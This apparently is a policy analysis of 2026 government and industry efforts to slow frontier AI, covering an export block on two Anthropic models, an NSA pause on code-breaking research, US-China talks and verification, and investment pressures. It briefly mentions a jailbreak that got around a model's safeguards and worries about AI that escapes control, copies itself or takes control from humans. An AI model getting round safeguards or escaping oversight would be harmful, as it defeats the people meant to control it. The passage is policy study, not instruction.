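Some authority over AI has moved to security agencies. Under Biden's memorandum, the Commerce Department's institute was the main point of contact for companies. Under Trump's order, the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency run the scheme and consult Commerce among others. BGR notes that the Commerce Secretary was added to that part of the order after the draft stage.

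In October Trump created a federal AI task force, which he calls the "Super Intelligence Force", with the declared goal of keeping America in the lead. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer regulator, among its members.

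Civilian officials seem to have kept their access to the companies, though. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that when AI companies made worrying progress on code-breaking in 2026, they told both the NSA and CAISI. The June block also came from the Commerce Department, a civilian department using a security power. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a House hearing in July that the department assessed models at CAISI.

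There is less evidence about staff. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the people and skills to test the best models properly. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler's bureau asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Neither his view nor the budget request shows that civilian testers lost staff to security agencies.

CAISI had little authority to lose, because neither it nor its predecessor could ever block a model. The main loss for civilian officials is the prospect of becoming the regulator that Biden's approach seemed to be leading towards.

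### The June block

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It was an "is informed" letter, which the export bureau can use to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

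Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the legal basis for the controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that he feared such diversion, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

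News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why these two models posed the risk. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company believed officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said it had seen a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, already known software flaws that other companies' models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but outsiders can't easily check either account.

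The legal case for the block was weak in several places:

- The regulation on military intelligence covers a fixed list of countries, but the letter covered foreigners from everywhere, including allies.
- The export bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the software itself stays put. People who use Claude never receive the model, only its answers.
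- Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the bureau didn't have it.

The government might reply that access to a model gives away some of the technology, because a foreign company can train a copy on enough of the model's answers (a technique called distillation). The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this is unconvincing because export rules already exempt the finished form of ordinary software when foreigners receive it inside the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

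A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but the block ended before any judge had settled the question. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had written to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had, whether rival models could do the same things, what would persuade him to lift the controls and who would make that decision (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

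The block ended through private negotiation. On June 26, after two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5, Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days. According to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

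Those terms may matter more than the 18 days. Trump's order says it authorizes no compulsory licensing, but it leaves other laws in place, and Commerce used one of them to impose a licence ten days later. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary path. A company deciding whether to show the government its next model will remember what happened to Anthropic, so the review is less voluntary in practice than on paper.

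Fear of foreign spies doesn't fully explain the block either. S&P Global notes that as of mid-July, the export bureau had added no entities to its trade blacklist since October 2025, its longest gap since 2008. A government preoccupied with keeping technology from China would probably have used the blacklist more.

### The request to stop code-breaking research

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that their models were advancing unexpectedly fast on the mathematics behind encryption, which protects banking, messages and most other internet traffic. VandeHei reports that the companies hadn't broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause that work, partly because it feared China would steal the results.

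Accounts differ on how far they complied. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had paused. Sources quoted in a Reuters report, which The Jerusalem Post carried as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, said that all three had paused, Anthropic in October and Google in November. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced new safeguards against people using their models to find such weaknesses, but their statement did not announce a pause.

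The same Reuters sources said the NSA is now considering firmer rules. Under these rules, people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would see important findings first, and ordinary customers' models would be less able to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking.

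Critics quoted in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) doubt that the plan can work. The companies employ researchers from all over the world, and a clearance rule could bar foreign staff from continuing research they had started. Other countries would also continue the research. The security expert Christopher Soghoian said, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He also pointed out that the NSA both protects codes and breaks them, so outsiders can't know which job its requests for secrecy serve.

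The request is a policy brake only in a narrow sense, because it slows one line of research that companies pursue with their models while they can keep making the models more capable in general. A request is also weaker than an order, though after what happened in June, companies may not see much difference.

VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He names none of the models, and one journalist's account of private conversations is not strong evidence. But if he is right, the administration has slowed AI more often than published measures show, even though it publicly opposes doing so.

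### How security brakes differ from civilian ones

New York's pause on permits for large data centres is the closest civilian comparison, since most of the stronger federal proposals are still bills.

| | June block | NSA request | New York pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Two finished models; foreigners by law, everyone in practice | Code-breaking research at up to three companies | State permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more |
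| Duration | 18 days | Since October at Anthropic; no known end | Until officials finish a study, perhaps a year |
| Openness | Private letter; Bloomberg published it four days later | Secret for months | Published order with stated purposes and exemptions |
| Appeal | Licence application, private talks, an uncertain lawsuit | None known | Ordinary state courts |

Security brakes start quickly because few people have to agree. Kessler said his bureau didn't need other departments to review the June letter before sending it, although it normally consults the State, Defense and Energy departments on licence applications. Security brakes can end just as quickly, since nobody has to repeal anything. Lutnick published no test that Anthropic had to pass, so neither its competitors nor Congress could tell what would trigger or end the next block.

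The bureau's decisions are also harder to challenge in court, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts them from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that people normally use to sue federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but it can't simply argue that the decision was unreasonable. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, under a law with a transparent and fair process. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat at the July hearing, objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies.

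There is some justification for secrecy about weaknesses in encryption. Bitcoin lost more than 20% of its value after the NSA and technology companies warned publicly in early December that some widely used encryption was weaker than people had thought. Explaining precisely what a model can break might also help criminals. These reasons apply much less to keeping the legal basis for a block, or the conditions for lifting it, secret.

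Kapoor and Narayanan consider a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts before any harm has occurred, burdens people who wouldn't cause the harm, and bypasses normal procedure. The June block did all three. It also hurt security, because defenders used the blocked models to find flaws. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models set back the cyber capabilities of American allies. Civilian brakes can also be extraordinary. Hochul imposed New York's pause by executive order, before the study that is supposed to establish the harm.

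The security brakes of 2026 rest on export law, which applies only when something goes abroad or reaches a foreigner. A company that trained a model with American staff and showed it to nobody else would export nothing, however dangerous the model was. The law could still slow training indirectly, because the leading companies depend on foreign researchers, and the June letter cut off Anthropic's foreign researchers. But a government that wanted to stop a training run because it feared the AI itself would need another legal power, or would have to use espionage as a pretext.

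Kapoor and Narayanan expect governments to want more and more of these powers because other developers can match a restricted capability within months. Each restriction soon fails unless officials extend it to more models, more companies or published research. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, security brakes will become more common as AGI approaches, and each will cause only a short delay.

### Whether security framing changes public opinion

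Officials can use secret letters without the public's consent, but Congress might have to consider it before turning such powers into law. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe randomly assigned people to read short texts about an AI arms race between the United States and China. One was nationalist, another warned that a race could be dangerous, and a third appealed to common humanity. People who read the warning agreed more with cooperating with China than with spending more on military AI. The results suggest that which danger people hear about affects their views, but the survey didn't cover regulation.

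More recent polls are more relevant to the question but don't settle it. In Gallup's poll, thinking about rival countries raised support for AI weapons, yet most people in Swartz's poll still wanted stricter rules. These results are compatible because people can want both safer companies and a stronger army. Fear of China may raise support for building AI more than it lowers support for regulating it.

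A better experiment would describe the same block on a model to three randomly chosen groups, telling one that it kept the model from Chinese spies, telling another that the model might escape its developers' control, and giving the third no reason. None of these surveys did that. Support might well be highest in the group told about spies, since people already distrust China and wouldn't have to believe anything unusual about AI.

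## How far rivalry with China rules out slowing down

The most common American argument against slowing AI is that any US slowdown would let China catch up, so no US government will accept one. The first half is a claim about the technology, and the second is a prediction about politicians. Either could be true without the other. For example, officials who believed that a three-month pause would lose the race would refuse it just as firmly if they were wrong.

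Whether an American slowdown lets China catch up depends on how long the slowdown lasts compared with the American lead, whether Chinese developers can keep advancing without new American work to learn from, and whether China slows down too. If the plan relies on China slowing down, the United States has to be able to check that it has.

### The size of the lead

The best independent estimate is close to David Sacks's figure of six to nine months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This compares only public models, so the real American lead is larger if American companies are holding back more than Chinese ones.

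The gap in chips seems to be much wider. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending the administration's export policy, so his estimate is not neutral. The best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened the rules further, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

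If China is years behind in chips but only months behind in models, its developers must be making up the difference, perhaps by using foreign chips, getting more out of each chip, or learning from other companies' models.

A seven-month lead also puts a country further ahead when AI is improving quickly. If progress doubles in speed, the same lead is twice as large a gap in what the models can do. As AGI approaches, officials may therefore be much less willing to give up a lead of a few months than they would be today.

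### How much China learns from American models

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much their models improved. Chinese developers also do original research and publish a good deal of it. But companies would be unlikely to make this much effort if they had little to gain from American models.

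*AI regulation could boost US security and slow China* argues, contrary to the usual view, that a brake on American companies could also slow China. If Chinese developers depend on American models, they would have less to copy.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let L be the American lead in months, T the length of an American pause, and s the speed at which China advances during the pause, as a share of its usual speed. The lead that remains is

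L − s × T

If the United States had a seven-month lead and paused for six months, it would end the pause one month ahead with China at full speed (s = 1), four months ahead with China at half speed, and five and a half months ahead with China at quarter speed. These are illustrations, because nobody has measured s.

In practice s would change during the pause. Chinese developers could go on learning from the American models already on sale, so they would hardly slow down at first, but they would slow down later as they ran out of things to copy. China's dependence on American work therefore makes it harder for China to overtake the United States than to catch up with it, which would do little to reassure an official who wants the United States to stay ahead.

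Whether a brake helps China catch up also depends on what it restricts. If a ban stops training but lets companies keep selling their current models, foreign companies can still copy those models. A block on release lets American developers keep training while denying foreign companies the newest model's answers. It costs the developer income but might lengthen the American lead, so the argument that China would catch up is a poor objection to a measure like the June block on two Claude models.

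### What the argument did in September

Trump relied on the rivalry argument when company leaders called for a slowdown. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland, as quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). He then told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme" for AI.

The companies also worried about China but drew a different conclusion. Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in the same essay where he warned of a "significant national security risk" if Chinese companies pulled ahead. Sam Altman, who also scaled back development at OpenAI, wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", which leaves open whether Chinese pressure could justify it.

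Meanwhile the two governments were already talking. At a summit in Beijing in May, they had agreed to hold a new round of AI safety talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Bessent said, a week before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, that the United States was open to discussing risks both countries face. He wanted common ground on dangers such as AI agents that escape control, according to *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (星島日報, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during trade talks just before the visit, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

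When the visit ended on September 25, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet next by November, and a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and neither contains any limit on development. The White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, but the Chinese text still calls it AI. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from getting worse.

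So the rivalry was a reason to refuse limits but not talks. At the summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But he had also dismissed Amodei's warning as a hoax. A president who doesn't believe in the danger would probably reject a slowdown even if China had no AI industry, so what happened in September is weak evidence that rivalry was the deciding factor. A refusal from a president who took the danger seriously would be stronger evidence.

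### What came of the dialogue

Chinese officials seem to have wanted the November meeting to deal with specifics. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published on October 2 by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. It suggests that the two countries should first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, and what happens if one of them doesn't. California state senator Jerry McNerney told the account that his state could try out cooperation first if Washington was slow.

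Bessent's plans were more modest. On November 10 he said he expected the two sides to set up the channel and share good practice on testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that these plans included no commitment to slow development. A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

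Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks. According to China's account of the meeting, Trump also called for cooperation, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the account describes no specific safety mechanism. The same day, Trump told other Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation that could stifle AI.

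Bessent reported the most definite result the next day, saying that both presidents had agreed that AI should never take major military action without a human being involved. This goes further than a statement by Joe Biden and Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agreement also covers only what armies do with AI and leaves companies free to build more capable models, so it isn't a policy brake.

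It is unclear whether the dialogue took place by the end of November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, and their governments could count that as the promised exchange. But five days later, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri, the law professor who criticizes the "Regulation Sacrifice", still described the next round as planned for November. Neither government seems to have published results from a separate session. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

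Abiri thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. An agreement on those requirements could be a brake if it made companies wait for tests to finish.

### China's own position

Xi has repeatedly called for human control of AI. In Washington he said China and the United States could ensure "that the development of AI is always under human control", and he made the same appeal in Shenzhen, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In July he had asked for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai.

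Chinese officials take the risk of losing control of AI more seriously than many Americans assume. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2024, warns that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to take control from humans. However, the framework is guidance and does not limit how capable a model may be.

China's binding rules mostly concern what companies release to the public. The security assessments the government kept in 2023 cover some public services, but not research and development that a company doesn't release. These assessments can delay a release, so in that sense China already has a mild brake. But they wouldn't stop a Chinese company from training a much more powerful model for internal use.

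None of these statements or rules includes an offer to slow down, and a government could promise human control while racing to build the most powerful AI that humans can control. The two countries also disagree about who should make the rules. The Chinese foreign ministry said in September that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). That is close to what Trump calls a globalist scheme.

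Outside analysts interpret China's position differently. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that concern about catastrophic risks had spread from Chinese scientists to policymakers. Former American officials who spoke to Vincent Chow valued the talks mainly as a way for Washington to learn about China's progress and weaknesses, which it could do even if China wasn't sincere. The analysts ABC News interviewed expected small steps at most. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said that both countries wanted to avoid catastrophe but that their belief in AI's competitive value made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

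Being behind gives China another reason for caution. A pause that bound both countries equally would preserve the American lead, especially if Washington kept restricting chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over chips and export controls remained unsettled after Shenzhen. Beijing might reasonably suspect that an American offer to slow down together was meant to keep China in second place. Washington could ease that suspicion by relaxing the chip controls, but China could then catch up faster if the deal collapsed.

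### Checking that the other side has slowed

Some brakes are much easier to check than others. If both countries agreed to delay releases, each could see whether the other's companies had put a new model on sale. A ban on training is harder to check, because satellites can find a large data centre but can't show whether its chips are training a forbidden model.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of this problem, finds that countries could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI development in six largely independent ways, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programs for whistleblowers. But engineers have yet to build or seriously test many of these tools. If AGI is two or three years away, that work would have to begin almost immediately.

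None of the 2026 agreements includes inspections. The incident channel depends on honesty, since the country whose model has escaped decides whether to report it. 玉渊谭天 proposes consequences for failing to report, but these would help only if the other country could find out about the incident some other way. The promise about military AI is even harder to check, because an outsider can't tell whether a person made a decision or merely approved a machine's choice.

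Katzke and Futerman argue that imperfect inspections could still work. But inspectors need to catch cheating before it matters, and how long they have depends on the size of the lead. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead, both countries stop training, and China secretly carries on. If inspectors discover this within three months, the United States can resume with a lead of at least four months. A two-month lead would be gone if they took the full three months. The leading country can therefore accept weaker inspections while its lead is large, which is a reason to negotiate early. China has no such margin, because any American cheating would put China further behind.

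### Which brakes the rivalry blocks

| American brake | What it does to the lead | How much the rivalry stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Block on releasing a model | Little, and it may hinder copying | Hardly at all; the government imposed one in June |
| Training pause of up to three months, alone | Shortens it by three months at most | Somewhat, mainly because officials fear a longer one |
| Training pause of a year, alone | Could eliminate it | Almost completely |
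| Training pause with China | Preserves it if both comply | Less, but each side must trust or inspect the other |

Rivalry with China therefore does not rule out every American slowdown. It is a good argument against a long training pause by the United States alone, but not against blocking the release of models, which can even help the United States compete. Whether it rules out a short pause depends on how large officials think the American lead is and whether they expect the pause to end on time.

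A joint pause would answer the objection that China will catch up. But in the RAND model the outcome depends on the less worried government, and in late 2026 neither government was asking for a pause. Trump openly opposed one, while Xi asked for human control and common rules but did not propose slowing development. The fact that neither leader has sought a joint pause is at least as big an obstacle as each one's fear that the other would cheat.

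As AGI gets closer, the rivalry will probably rule out more ways of slowing down, because even a short pause by one country will look like a serious disadvantage and inspectors will have less time to catch cheating. The rivalry may also make blocks on release more common, because more powerful models are more attractive to copy or steal.

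## Whether sunk investment makes the industry resist

American officials usually cite fear of China as the reason for not slowing AI, and say less about money. But companies, lenders and shareholders have committed enormous sums to AI and could lose much of that money under a strict policy brake, which gives the industry a reason to fight any slowdown. Even so, the leaders of four rival AI companies said in September 2026 that they wanted to go slower.

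### How much money is committed

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) puts their combined forecast for the year at $720 to $740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January, and thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Most of this spending is on data centres and chips, though Amazon's total also includes its warehouses.

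The four companies used to cover such spending easily from their own income. Their free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. Google has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its capital spending for 2026.

Borrowing has filled part of the gap. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of November 13 put debt issued for advanced computing at over $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This debt made up about 31% of new investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies, up from under 6%, according to a summary by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The largest American banks have nearly $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, utilities and others involved in financing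 the boom (EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026)).

Much of the risk is not on balance sheets. Cailian Press reports that the Fed counted about $3 trillion in future leases and guarantees for data centres. Chip makers often guarantee that chips used as collateral will keep a certain value, and some also own shares in the companies that buy them. If a brake made chips less valuable, a chip maker could lose sales and have to pay out on its guarantees at the same time as its shareholdings lost value.

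AI's share of US growth is harder to measure. Spending of $730 billion equals a little over 2% of annual US output, but some of it happens abroad. Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated in 2025 that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of that year. That figure overstates AI's contribution because it includes ordinary computing and doesn't subtract imported equipment.

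The stock market also depends heavily on the same companies. Seven large technology companies made up about a third of the S&P 500's value in late 2025, and the Fed attributes high share prices partly to enthusiasm for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most valuable AI companies, were still private in September 2026. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to more than $2 trillion.

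### Why past spending can matter to a rational investor

A rational investor ignores sunk costs, which are gone whatever happens next, but people often don't. In a 1985 experiment by the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer, theatregoers who had paid full price for a season ticket went to more plays in the first half of the season than those randomly given a discount. Politicians who have promised voters a data-centre boom may find it just as hard to abandon it.

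But even a rational company has more reason to resist a shutdown once it has invested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company plans a data centre that will cost $50 billion and earn $60 billion. If the government shuts the project down before work starts, the company loses the $10 billion profit it expected. Once it has spent $40 billion, it needs to spend only $10 billion more to collect the full $60 billion, so a shutdown would cost it $50 billion. It now has five times as much to lose, counting only future income and future costs.

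How much the industry resists also depends on the kind of brake. Suppose a ban on training new models would still let the data centre earn $45 billion from customers who use existing ones.

| Government measure | Company's loss if it comes before construction | Company's loss if it comes after $40 billion is spent |
|---|---|---|
| Training ban, customers still served | $10 billion | $15 billion |
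| Complete shutdown | $10 billion | $50 billion |

Sunk investment therefore increases the industry's resistance mainly to brakes that leave machines idle. A training ban that lets companies keep serving customers costs the machines' owner only slightly more if it is imposed after construction rather than before, unless demand for existing models is much weaker than assumed here.

Idle chips also lose value quickly. Google told investors that its servers generally have useful lives of six years, and that servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of its technical spending last quarter, or up to $33 billion. If the equipment bought in just that quarter sat unused for a year, Google would lose roughly a sixth of its working life, worth about $5.5 billion.

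Expected profits are larger than anything already spent. The four companies' capital spending over their whole history comes to about $2 trillion. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, thinks its cloud business alone could reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic has described a potential market of $30 trillion. If investors believe such forecasts, expected profits give them more reason to resist policy brakes than past spending does, and that reason should grow as AGI seems closer.

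The people who hold these hopes have political influence because they are organized. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. A chip maker can pay lobbyists to follow a single clause of a bill, while a voter whom that clause would make slightly safer will probably never read it.

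Governments may also hesitate to slow AI development for fear of a market crash, which would hurt pension savers and borrowers far from the AI industry. There is little evidence that this fear has guided decisions. Trump did ask why the leaders of an industry would want regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", as Garekar reports, but he talked much more about China and about AI danger being a hoax. Financial worry could also slow AI development, because regulators trying to protect banks might make them hold more capital against data-centre loans.

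### What the company leaders asked for

Amodei published his call for a slowdown at 10 a.m. on Saturday, September 12. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops AI models, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30, and Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct that evening (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Microsoft's Satya Nadella also indicated agreement. Nvidia's Jensen Huang dismissed the risks as overblown, and Trump agreed with him in a live phone call to Huang two days later.

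Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development over the summer, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown him what a more capable group of agents might do. He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this alone and asked governments to require it of others.
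- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

Only the second and third steps could slow AI much, and both came with conditions. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. He hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research. But if the American lead is about seven months, as Epoch AI estimates for public models, the United States couldn't gain even a year within that limit unless China also slowed or fell further behind.

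*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the idea into principles for a law, including risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to stop AI from completely taking over its own improvement. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so the policy brake he is asking for is much gentler than the one Sanders and Casar propose.

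A coordinated slowdown might also cost the companies less than it seems. Each spends heavily on training because its rivals do. If all of them trained less, each would save money and could sell its current models for longer. That makes their request easier to believe, since a slowdown wouldn't ruin them, as Trump supposed it would. It is also why they need legal permission, since agreements between rivals to hold back can violate competition law.

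### Alarm, liability or capture

Alarm spread well beyond the chief executives, which is the best evidence that it was sincere. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. They issued it before Coxon's resignation and the political panic of September, so they weren't reacting to either. But they did not call for an immediate slowdown.

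Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Giving up a public offering could be a sign of sincerity, though a weaker one for a company that was trying to raise at least $30 billion privately. Anthropic kept preparing its own listing. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic did warn investors that its technology could pose catastrophic risks, but companies also list risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

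Sacks suspected that the companies feared being sued, writing that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He was right about the exposure, as California's November lawsuit against OpenAI showed. But a company that mainly wanted to escape liability would probably ask for a law that protected anyone who followed the rules. Amodei instead wrote, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that complying with AI legislation should not shield companies from liability, and he opposed broad preemption of state laws. Fear of lawsuits could still make a company more careful, as liability law intends, and a company that fears lawsuits can also be truly alarmed.

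Sacks also alleged "regulatory capture", in which the leading companies would use safety rules to hold back newer rivals. Karpf, who wants much tougher regulation than Sacks does, makes a similar complaint. He thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which is ahead and already follows many of the practices it wants to make compulsory. He also doubts that evaluators can stay independent without government enforcement, because they will either be paid far less than the people they check or want jobs alongside them.

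The capture theory explains industry support for an auditing requirement better than support for a speed limit. A rich company can handle audits more easily than a new one can, but a limit on how fast the best models improve first restricts the companies that have them. A leading company might still welcome the limit if it also stopped followers from catching up. Musk's support fits the theory poorly if his company is behind, although a follower may like a rule that slows the leader.

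Sacks wrote that if the companies didn't slow down voluntarily, people would know they had been seeking regulatory capture or playing election politics. Anthropic has since delayed a training run, so it has at least partly passed that test. But the test can't prove much either way, because a company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone. And if a financial interest discredits Amodei, it also discredits Sacks, who invests in AI, and Huang, who sells the chips.

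### What the companies did with their money

The September agreement has had no visible effect on the companies' spending plans. Google kept its 2026 forecast at $195 to $205 billion. In October, about six weeks after Hassabis endorsed a slower pace, it told investors that spending would "increase significantly in 2027". Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald attributes the cut to late deliveries by suppliers.

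Amodei never asked companies to stop building data centres, so building them isn't necessarily hypocritical. But the companies are buying the means to go faster later. If customers don't use all the new capacity, the companies will be tempted to use the rest for training.

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia also increased their spending on federal lobbying, to about $7.5 million from July to September, 61% more than a year earlier. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company.

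These totals are a poor measure of resistance, because spending grew fastest at Anthropic, the developer asking for the strictest rules. Anthropic almost tripled its spending to $3.53 million in the first half of the year, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years (digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*). A safety campaigner told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but POGO notes that some of the companies favor more oversight. Gold reports that the AI companies lobbied on antitrust, which would also fit Amodei's second step, though they may have had other reasons.

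AI companies also spend little on lobbying compared with what they invest. Meta spent almost $6,000 on capital projects for every dollar it spent on lobbying that quarter. Companies with this much at stake could lobby many times more if Congress came close to passing a law they feared. They already spend far more on elections than on lobbying. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies and their leaders to political groups before the midterms, though that total includes donors with opposing aims.

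### Which parts of the industry resist

| Part of the industry | What a brake could cost it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Income from new models, partly offset by lower training costs if rivals slow too | Want a coordinated slowdown; Amodei opposes a pause |
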